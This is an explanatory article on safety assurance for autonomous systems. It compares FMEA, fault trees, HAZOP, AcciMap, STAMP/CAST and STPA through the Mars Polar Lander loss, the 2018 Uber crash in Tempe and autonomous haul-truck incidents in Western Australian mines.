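# Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Sociotechnical Settings: STPA, Systems-Theoretic Accident Models and Related Standards

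## What has to be assured when a machine works among people?

Safety assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Engineers have long sought it for railways, aircraft and chemical plants, and they now need it for autonomous systems, which can operate without human control.

Some autonomous systems are old and have good safety records. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. A self-driving car has no barrier around it, and neither does a "cobot", a factory robot that works beside people. Whether such a machine hurts anybody depends partly on its operators, the technicians who maintain it, the managers who set its schedule and the regulators who let it run. A sociotechnical system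 is made up of the people, organisations and technology whose joint behaviour produces the outcome. A work system within it is the people, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation through which a particular job gets done, such as loading lorries on a night shift. McDermid and colleagues note that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may present different hazards from a physically identical one in a factory, so evidence from the factory does little to establish that the robot is safe in the home.

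### The Mars Polar Lander

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a favourite teaching case in this field, although it involved no bystanders. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause from design documents and ground tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board could not rule out other causes but had little doubt that the probable cause was software that shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground.

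Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the surface, and the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over. The legs swung out at about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the jolt typically made the sensors give a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown whenever two readings in a row were positive, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was always enough. The code never erased this record. At 40 metres the software ran a health check on the sensors, which had stopped signalling contact by then and passed, and it then shut down the engines because of the stored touchdown. The lander, moving at about 13 metres per second, fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead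 of the planned 2.4.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides, slightly oversimplifies this as an accident in which every component performed exactly as designed and none failed. The sensors did behave as their engineers knew they would, and no part broke or wore out. But the system requirements forbade any use of the sensor data above a set altitude, and whoever carried the requirements over into the software specification left that one out. The programmers met their specification, but the resulting software violated a system requirement.

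JPL found other lapses of the same kind. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, and two weeks later a code review went ahead without the engineer responsible for the sensor. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, found a wiring error that had hidden the sensor signals, and fixed it, but never repeated the deployment. The flaw emerged only when an engineer testing the 2001 lander accidentally pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

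The case shows the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification asks, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable outcomes, and it is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. The lander's software was reliable, since it would have cut the engines on every flight given the same signal, so a spare computer running the same code would not have helped. The redundancy in the legs probably made matters worse, because any one of the three sensors could stop the engines. That was a sensible guard against a sensor missing the ground, but it also meant that a false signal from any one of them was enough. A system can also be unreliable but safe. For example, a delivery robot that halts for no reason several times an hour is unreliable but, on most floors, quite safe.

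### Losses, hazards and risk

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a loss as any outcome that stakeholders will not accept. This includes deaths, injuries and wrecked machines, and can include a failed mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. In their example, a nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the city is, and the plant's designers may control neither. The definition excludes causes, so a vehicle too close to a person is a hazard whatever brought it there, but brake failure is not. It also excludes states that the system needs in order to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight.

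Risk usually means how likely a harm is, combined with how bad it would be. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US advisory report from the National Academies, describes the usual order of work as identifying hazards, rating the likelihood and consequences of each, and then developing safeguards. Likelihood is the harder of the two to rate, because a sentence missing from a specification has no failure rate to measure, as a valve does on a test bench. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, therefore defines risk by the power of the controls that keep a system within its safety constraints, not by the probability of failures. This definition suits software better, but it gives up the number that lets a manager compare a better brake with a better fence.

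The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) for which designers intend an autonomous system. The National Academies describe a driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the system detects when it is outside those conditions and does not operate. But if it relies on a camera and a trained model to detect fog, it will sometimes be wrong.

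A learning-enabled function gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a written specification. Investigators of the lander could compare two requirements documents and find the missing sentence. This isn't possible with a trained vision model, because its only specification is its data, which never cover every combination of inputs. The National Academies mention a model for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

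### FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Engineers had methods for finding hazards long before systems included machine-learned functions, and three of these methods are still widely used. A driverless pallet truck in a warehouse can illustrate each one.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the truck's parts and the ways each can fail, then traces the consequences upward. For example, a brake spring might snap and let the truck roll down the ramp, which the analyst would rate as severe and address by fitting a second spring. The method is thorough about hardware and good at exposing single points of failure, where one broken part is enough to cause harm. But it assumes that accidents begin with a part failing, and that studying the parts one at a time will show how they act together. For the lander's leg sensors, the obvious failures to list are "dead"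 and "stuck on". Engineers tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and it responded correctly, but nobody tested it with the brief signal that a healthy sensor gave.

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as "truck strikes a worker", and works back through AND and OR gates to basic events. The truck strikes a worker if the worker is in its path AND it does not stop; it does not stop if the scanners miss the worker OR the brakes fail. The analyst then calculates the probability of the unwanted event from the probabilities of the basic events. For independent events A and B, an AND gate gives P(A) × P(B), and an OR gate gives P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Suppose the truck has two scanners and each misses a person once in 1,000 encounters.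 If the misses are independent, both scanners miss once in a million encounters. But if the same dust blinds both, they could both miss as often as once in 1,000, and a tree that omits the dust would understate that rate by up to a factor of 1,000.

Such a tree represents an accident as a chain of failures. As Thomas describes it, every event is a fault that either happens or does not, and causes run in one direction without loops. Leveson and Thomas add that the probabilities make sense only for random events, which software design errors are not. They also write that methods of this family cannot identify causes such as flawed software requirements, but the lander is weak evidence for that claim. After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the coming landing that included a premature touchdown signal. The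 tree had identified the right problem, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the team with no concerns, and that account of the code turned out to be wrong.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, looks for more than broken parts. A team goes through the design section by section, states what each flow or signal should do, and applies guide words such as no, more, less, reverse, early and late. For the truck's stop command, "late" prompts the team to consider radio delay, and "no" prompts it to consider dead spots between the racks. A command can be late even when nothing has failed. Leveson, a critic of the older methods, calls HAZOP very powerful and credits it with looking at deviations as well as failures. She describes one at a fertiliser plant in which an experienced team produced 436 actions, mostly on matters such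 as interlocks, alarms and procedures, but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

Analysts using HAZOP assume that the design intent is right and look for danger in departures from it. Applying the guide word "early" to the lander's touchdown signal might well have led them to ask the right question. The method is less effective when the intended behaviour is itself hazardous.

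The older methods are still useful. Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions held, or nearly held, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. McDermid and colleagues keep FMEA in their process for autonomous systems and adapt HAZOP to look for errors in machine perception.

### Emergence in a warehouse aisle

Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact and that no part has it by itself. For example, suppose a pallet truck stops when its front scanner detects an obstacle and restarts once the view has been clear for five seconds, so that a stray box does not hold it up all night. The site also has a fire rule that anyone who finds an aisle blocked must clear it at once. A strip of loose plastic wrap hangs down in front of the scanner, and the truck stops in an aisle. Following the rule, an operator pulls the wrap away and steps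 into the gap between the truck's side and the racking to bundle it up. The front scanner does not cover that gap. Five seconds later the truck pulls off, turns, and pins the operator against the rack.

The scanner worked, the restart delay matched its specification and the operator obeyed the rule. The truck would have stayed where it was if it had needed a manual restart. If there had been no fire rule, the operator might have called a technician, who would have switched the truck off first. Reviewers who looked only at the truck could easily approve the restart feature, and those who looked only at the fire procedures could approve the rule. To find the hazard in advance, somebody has to analyse the truck, the operator and the rule together.

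Leveson and Thomas report a less serious but real case from Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to tow them ashore.

### Accident models, analysis methods and assurance standards

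People often confuse accident models, analysis methods and assurance standards. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. One model explains them as chains of failures, while another, STAMP, explains them as the result of inadequate control. An analysis method is a procedure that a team can complete, such as FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP. An assurance standard is a published agreement about what a developer must do or show. IEC 61508 covers programmable safety systems across industries, while other standards apply to a single sector. For example, the car industry has a standard on SOTIF, the safety of a function that works as built but whose design or perception may be inadequate.

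Leveson and Thomas insist that STAMP is not an analysis method, so an engineer who reports having "used STAMP" has not identified the method used. The model still shapes the analysis, because every hazard analysis, according to the *STPA Primer*, rests on some conception of how and why accidents occur. A team that pictures accidents as chains of failures will tend to record mostly failures. McDermid and colleagues observe that standards for autonomy generally set goals and name assessment methods only in broad terms. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same goals after very different analyses, and perhaps only one would have considered where the operator is standing when a truck restarts.

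## How do systems-theoretic models explain an accident?

Systems-theoretic models treat safety as a control problem involving people and machines, from the legislature down to the shop floor. They explain an accident by identifying how control became inadequate. Much of this thinking goes back to Jens Rasmussen of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants, but accident records led them to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally legislation.

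### Rasmussen's levels and the drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranged everyone involved on six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, rules, policies and plans pass down through the levels, and people at each one add details that those above could not have known. Logs, incident reports and reviews pass back up. The levels change at different speeds. Rasmussen noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, and the technology had often changed by then.

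Rules also leave people a lot of latitude. An instruction usually covers one task in isolation, but a worker has several to handle at once, so hardly anyone follows instructions to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by working to rule, which means following their instructions exactly. After almost any accident, an investigator can therefore find somebody who broke a rule, and often that person was doing what everybody did.

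Rasmussen pictured the available ways of working as a space with three edges. The company goes bankrupt past one edge, the workload becomes unacceptable past another, and the work is no longer safe past the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to avoid overload, and both tend to move practice towards the safety edge. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people vary how they do a job from day to day and keep the variations that save money or effort. Rasmussen called the result migration towards the boundary of acceptable performance.

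Backup protections can hide the drift. If a plant has three defences and one lapses, nothing happens, so nobody notices. Whether one department's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts other departments have already taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes equipment the shipyard had added, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, a transfer to Zeebrugge that changed the docking procedure, and time pressure from operations managers. The people making these decisions worked in different parts of the business and could not see how their decisions combined. He argued that if the final mistake in such an accident had been avoided, something else would very likely have caused an accident later.

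The evidence for migration is weaker than its popularity suggests. Rasmussen drew on court reports about the Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters, a sample that leaves out companies that drifted without an accident or never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift under pressure for better performance. His assumptions are therefore enough to generate the behaviour, but a simulation cannot establish how common it is in real organisations.

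His advice on prevention follows from this model. Wider safety margins help less than expected because people adapt and use them up, and safety campaigns work only while someone sustains them. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it.

### AcciMap

AcciMap maps an accident onto Rasmussen's levels. His example is a lorry that spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The bottom of the map shows the road and its surroundings, with snow, a narrow passage, another lorry blocking the way and a boulder at the roadside. The level above shows the sequence of events, in which the driver goes too fast, the lorry ends up in the ditch and the tank ruptures. Arrows lead up to the transport schedule, the tank supplier's design practice, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy.

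To build an AcciMap, an analyst takes each event, asks which decisions or conditions made it possible, places those at the right level, and repeats the question. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, begin with an "actor map", which lists, by level, everyone who shared responsibility for safety, and then ask what each of them did or failed to do. Because AcciMap has no built-in list of causes, it is easy to apply in any industry, but two analysts may draw rather different maps of the same accident.

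### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out STAMP in her 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. The paper called for a less subjective understanding of why accidents happen. A chain of events is subjective partly because the investigator decides where to stop tracing it back, and the last person who touched the controls is often a convenient place to stop.

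STAMP starts from safety constraints, which are limits that the system's behaviour must respect. For example, the driverless pallet truck in the warehouse must not move while somebody is standing within its reach. Each constraint needs an enforcer, such as an interlock, a supervisor or a law. Leveson and Stephanopoulos, writing about chemical plants, also include insurance companies' standards.

The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. It looks like Rasmussen's levels, but each line represents a particular command or report, so a missing report shows up as a gap. Each controller, human or machine, chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. The Mars Polar Lander's software had a false process model, which recorded that the craft had touched down. Shutting off the engines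 would have been the right command if that had been true.

Control can become inadequate in several ways:

- Nobody enforces a constraint, because nobody identified the hazard, because the controller follows a bad procedure or has a wrong process model, or because two controllers each leave the job to the other.
- A controller gives the right command, but it gets lost, arrives late or meets a faulty actuator (the brake or motor that should carry it out).
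- Feedback is missing, late or wrong, so the process model and the real situation drift apart.

Broken parts still count, as one reason among many why a constraint went unenforced.

CAST applies this model after an accident, while STPA applies it beforehand. The analyst identifies the loss and the hazard, states the constraints that should have prevented them, and draws the control structure as it was at the time. The analyst then examines each controller, usually from the bottom of the structure up, to establish what it was responsible for, what it did, how it represented the state of the system, and why its action seemed reasonable in its situation. Finally, the analyst identifies failures of coordination between controllers and makes recommendations.

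### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated without using CAST, but the findings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), fit readily into a control structure. The constraint was that the car must not hit anyone on the road. The controllers were the driving software, the safety operator in the driver's seat, Uber's managers, and the state and federal authorities.

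The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. The software tracked her continuously from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
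| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one, so it never built up a history showing something moving steadily across the road. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The correct label might have helped, since the software could project a pedestrian's path from her observed speed, but its designers had not included jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals.

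With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and hard braking was the only option. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking so that the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It could not, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

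The delay may have mattered less than the four seconds of bad predictions before it. Rough arithmetic from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within the same two limits, would still have led to an impact at 30 to 35 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and ran both systems together.

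The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. In practice, the car relied on her to brake in the situations where the software would not brake hard. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The cabin video shows her looking down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start responding.

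The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and presumably believed the car would cope. NTSB cites a large body of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. The software had been changing its classification of an object ahead for more than four seconds, but the tablet did not show this and no alert sounded, so the car gave her no reason to doubt it.

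**The company.** Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then introduced the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the video, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine, so managers knew that it happened. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video, and she had received a reward for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

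Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. Although the company's trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, the software that drove the same streets did not account for them.

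**The authorities.** Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, or to submit a safety plan, as long as somebody was in the car. Its transport department received no statement or application from Uber, so it had almost no information about the testing. Uber had chosen Arizona after a dispute with California regulators, who, according to Stanton and colleagues, revoked its cars' registrations because it refused to get a permit. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held Californian testing permits. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have it.

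The city also contributed to the crash. The central reservation beside the crash site had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. Tempe has since replaced the bricks with rocks.

### What a chain of events leaves out

In a short chain of events for this crash, Herzberg, a pedestrian with methamphetamine in her blood, crosses away from the crosswalk, the software misclassifies her, the operator is looking at her phone, and the car hits and kills Herzberg. This account is true, but it directs most of the attention to Herzberg and the operator. NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road, then lists Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators, its neglect of automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight as contributing factors.

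The chain omits decisions made months earlier and things that nobody did, such as reviewing the video. It also hides how the decisions depended on one another. Engineers could accept a car that held back its brakes because an operator would step in, managers could accept a single operator because the tablet had made the job easier, and Arizona could do without a review because there was a person in the car. All three decisions relied on one person's attention late in the evening. Rasmussen had written two decades before that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and here hardly anyone was checking the operator's attention.

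His idea of migration also fits fairly well. Cutting the crew to one saved money, and a television show relieves the tedium of watching a car drive itself. For about five months, neither had consequences that forced the company to reconsider.

### Eight methods applied to the same crash

Stanton and colleagues wanted to recommend an analysis method for a proposed road accident investigation branch in the UK, so they analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods, including AcciMap, CAST, fault trees and FRAM. Their actor map had 19 actors and their AcciMap had 39 decisions, actions and events, from which they derived 21 possible recommendations.

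They then rated the methods on four sets of criteria. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six of Rasmussen's levels. AcciMap also covered six of the seven principles of accident causation they took from Rasmussen, missing only migration because a static map does not show change over time. Most other methods covered five. The team recommended AcciMap, which tied with fault trees on methodological quality and came first on practicality.

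This comparison is useful as a demonstration of the methods but is weak evidence of which one is best. Two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who also invented AcciMap, so they favoured that method. The researchers scored practicality by their own judgement after trying each method on one crash. They acknowledge that there is little or no evidence on most of the methods' reliability (whether different analysts get the same result) or validity (whether the causes they find are the real ones).

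The team also relied on NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, and some of their facts turned out to be wrong. They wrote that the software had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt, that the road had no lighting, and that Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. NTSB later found that the software never identified her as a pedestrian, that street lights lit the road, and that Uber disabled the braking because of radar interference and conflicting commands. An AcciMap cannot detect such errors. The recommendation to leave the built-in braking on still holds, but Uber's engineers would not have learned from it that they had to solve the radar conflict first.

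The team's main complaints about CAST were the time and knowledge needed to draw the control structure and the method's assumption that relationships are hierarchical. They also found environmental factors hard to include. For example, the brick path goes at the bottom of an AcciMap, under surroundings, with an arrow to the crossing. In a control structure, the analyst has to treat the city as a controller and pedestrians as the process it controls, which is possible but a bit forced.

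### Can STAMP be wrong about an accident?

STAMP seems able to explain any accident, because an analyst can always describe an event that nobody prevented as a constraint that nobody enforced, and then find a place in the diagram where more feedback would have helped. If no conceivable accident could count against the model, its success at explaining the Tempe accident is not evidence for it. Hindsight adds to the problem. Other developers could test in Arizona under the same lax rules, and a diagram of their operations might have shown many of the same gaps even though there was no death to explain.

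The NTSB's investigation strengthens the objection. Its investigators found the missing supervision, the loss of the second operator and the absence of state review without using STAMP. A careful investigator can evidently reach the same findings without a diagram, at least with 20 months and the power to obtain records.

Defenders of STAMP can concede most of this. They see it as a way of deciding what to look for, and think it should be judged by the questions it prompts. For example, instead of ending an inquiry at "the operator was distracted", investigators would ask how her supervisors would have known, and a company can act on the answer. An analysis can also be useful without foreseeing the exact accident. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Marais, Dulac and Leveson (2004) accept that engineers usually cannot predict every scenario in a complex system,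 but argue that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes what has to be proved. If the value lies in the questions, explaining past accidents cannot establish it. Teams who ask them would have to find hazards that other teams miss, before anyone gets hurt. When Uber's managers cut the crew to one in 2017, they could have asked how they would know if an operator stopped watching the road, and the cameras already in the cars could have shown them.

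## How is an STPA carried out?

A team carries out an STPA in four steps. It states what it wants to prevent, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could occur. An autonomous haul truck that shares mine roads with crewed vehicles is a good example, because one such truck has collided with a crewed vehicle in Western Australia.

### The collision with the water cart

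*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, by Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart, a tanker that sprays mine roads to keep the dust down. The collision happened during a night shift at an open-pit mine. The report gives no date, but *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, puts it in 2015.

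A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at a junction and drive round a loop, which would bring it into position under an excavator. The loop had been released for use in the control system, but it had no signs at the junction or markings on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, had a display in the cab for following the truck's path, but was not fully aware of where the truck was going and took evasive action too late. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The collision caused minor injuries to the driver and significant damage to the truck.

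WorkSafe WA listed the causes as the crossing paths, the unmarked junction, the truck's speed and response time, the driver's incomplete awareness, and poor procedures for planning and assigning roads. None of these is a broken part. Anyone who analyses the mine with this list available will find the same causes, so the example can illustrate how STPA works but can't test its effectiveness.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

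The stakeholders first agree on the losses. For a mine, these might be:

- L-1: A person dies or is injured.
- L-2: A vehicle or other equipment suffers damage.
- L-3: The mine loses haulage time.

The team then draws a boundary around what the mine's designers and managers can control. The trucks, roads, software and crewed vehicles are inside it, and the weather is outside. In *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) advises beginners to start small, for example by leaving out maintenance or restarts, because even a narrow system can need a long analysis.

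Leaving something out of an STPA can mean missing a real hazard. Hassall and colleagues left collisions between two autonomous trucks out of their haulage example, which made sense in a study of how people interact with automation, but such collisions do happen. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an article in the mine safety press, mentions a slow-speed one that the state authorities were following up with Fortescue Metals Group. Similarly, a team that treated changes to the road map as the planning office's job would have excluded the control loop involving those changes from its analysis.

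Next come the hazards, each with the losses it can lead to. The team inverts each hazard to get a system constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | System constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A truck is closer to a crewed vehicle than the minimum separation | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-1: Trucks must keep the minimum separation from crewed vehicles |
| H-2: A truck moves while a person on foot is within its reach | L-1 | SC-2: Trucks must stay still while a person on foot is within reach |
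| H-3: A truck is off the usable road | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-3: Trucks must stay on the usable road |
| H-4: Trucks stand idle beyond a set time while there is rock to haul | L-3 | SC-4: Trucks must resume hauling within the set time |

H-4 endangers nobody, but including it shows that SC-1 and SC-4 can conflict. A truck that stops for every shadow satisfies SC-1 but violates SC-4, and managers who lose enough haulage time will look for ways to make it stop less often.

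Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard should specify the system, its unsafe condition and a link to losses. People new to the method often write a cause instead, such as "the truck's radar fails" or "the junction has no signs". A team that starts from radar failures may never consider a collision in which the radar works. "Heavy rain" is not a hazard either, because nobody at the mine can prevent it, though staff can prevent a truck from sliding off a wet road. "The truck operates unsafely" is circular, because the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas also suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. The team can split them later, for instance by dividing H-1 into braking, acceleration and steering problems.

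A constraint should not name a solution. A constraint such as "Fit a second radar" would settle the design before anyone had considered slower trucks or separate roads. Some constraints specify what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. For H-1, the system must detect that a truck has come too close and act to prevent a collision or reduce the harm.

### Step 2: the control structure

Hassall and colleagues describe enough haulage roles and commands to draw a simple control structure, with mine management at the top and the truck's engine, brakes and steering at the bottom.

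| Controller | Commands | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mine management | Set traffic rules, staffing and production targets | Incident reports, audits, output figures |
| Road-map editor | Release roads for truck use, withdraw them | Road surveys, confirmation of signs and markings |
| Control room | Assign routes, restrict speed, restart stopped trucks | Truck positions, alarms, radio reports from the pit |
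| Truck's driving software | Steer, accelerate, brake | Position, speed, detected obstacles |
| Crewed drivers | Drive their own vehicles, pause a truck from a screen in the cab | View of the road, signs, radio, truck paths on the screen |
| Maintenance crew | Shut trucks down, lock an area, return trucks to service | Mode lights on the truck, confirmation from the control room |

The diagram shows functions and leaves out the equipment that implements them. A route assignment may pass through a server, a radio network and an antenna, but at first the team draws one arrow from the control room to the truck and labels it "assign route". The team can leave out sensors and actuators until step 4. It can also start with one controller, one command and one controlled process, and add the rest as the design develops.

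Commands and feedback are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a driver radios that a boulder is blocking the road, the control room will stop the trucks, but the call is feedback because the driver has no authority over the control room. According to Leveson and Thomas, mislabelling a message usually does little harm, because the team will still consider whether it could be missing or late, in step 3 if they labelled it a command and in step 4 if they labelled it feedback.

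An arrow in the control structure shows that a channel exists, but not that messages arrive or that anyone reads or obeys them. For example, the water cart's display was a feedback channel, but its driver was still surprised.

The team looks for missing feedback by starting from each controller's responsibilities. For example, the road-map editor may be responsible for releasing a road only when its junctions have signs. The editor's process model then has to include whether the signs are up, so somebody in the pit has to report it. If the diagram has no arrow for that report, the team has found a gap before examining any unsafe commands.

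WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss involving two autonomous trucks that stopped, as they should, when a communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. Two operators went out to recover them manually, and both trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to board. A person on foot can hardly tell whether a stationary truck has shut down or is waiting for a signal. WorkSafe WA called for mines to define clearly the states in which people may approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable in the field. In a control structure, this is a requirement for better feedback to the maintenance crew.

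Leveson and Thomas note that control structures do not usually capture physical proximity or geometry, but a collision between vehicles at a junction depends on where the roads cross and how far each driver can see. The team therefore needs a plan of the mine as well, because it may draw the control structure correctly and still overlook the junction.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The team next considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when doing so is unsafe, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows these four ways for one command from the truck and one from a person.

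| Type | Truck's software: brake | Road-map editor: release a road |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | T-1: The software does not brake when a crewed vehicle is in the truck's path (H-1) | M-1: The editor does not release a road to a working excavator that no other road serves (H-4) |
| Provided | T-2: The software brakes too gently for the slope when a crewed vehicle is in the truck's path (H-1) | M-2: The editor releases a road while its junction has no signs or markings (H-1) |
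| Too early, too late or out of order | T-3: The software brakes more than a set time after a crewed vehicle enters the truck's path (H-1) | M-3: The editor releases a road before crewed drivers have received notice of it (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | T-4: The software stops braking while a crewed vehicle is still in the truck's path (H-1) | M-4: The editor keeps a road released after a rockfall has narrowed it (H-3) |

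The "set time" in T-3 is a placeholder for a number that engineers will calculate later. The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. Releasing a road has one here because the road stays open until the editor withdraws it. If "release" and "withdraw" were separate commands, the analysis would still cover the problem in M-4, but under another heading, as a late withdrawal.

A well-formed unsafe control action has five parts. In M-2, these are the source (the editor), the type (provided), the command (release a road), the context (while its junction has no signs or markings) and the link to a hazard (H-1). The context matters most, because a command that is unsafe in every context should not be in the design.

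A common mistake is to write the outcome instead of the context. In one of the workshops that Hassall and colleagues held to compare several methods, mining staff had 75 minutes to learn STPA and apply it to autonomous haulage. For the command to pause a truck before approaching it, they wrote under "too late" that the truck collides with other machines or with banks of earth. The entry gives the result but not when the command is too late, so nobody could turn it into a rule. A usable entry would be "A worker pauses the truck only after walking within its reach (H-2)".

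Another mistake is to put a belief into the context of an unsafe control action, as in "the editor releases the road when wrongly believing that the signs are up". False beliefs are causes, which the team looks for in step 4. Including one in the unsafe control action assumes an explanation too early, and the team will miss the case where the editor knows the signs are missing but releases the road because an excavator is standing idle.

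Leveson and Thomas say that teams should keep an item even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work when it is needed. A team might have been tempted to cross out M-2 because the water cart had its display and the truck could detect obstacles, but neither safeguard prevented this collision.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. The claim is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the proof does not cover the contexts that make a control action unsafe, so an analyst could still overlook a junction without signs or a crewed vehicle coming the other way.

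Each unsafe control action then becomes a constraint on its controller. The constraint from M-2 is that the editor must not release a road while its junction has no signs or markings. The constraint from T-3 is that the software must start braking within the set time after a crewed vehicle enters the truck's path.

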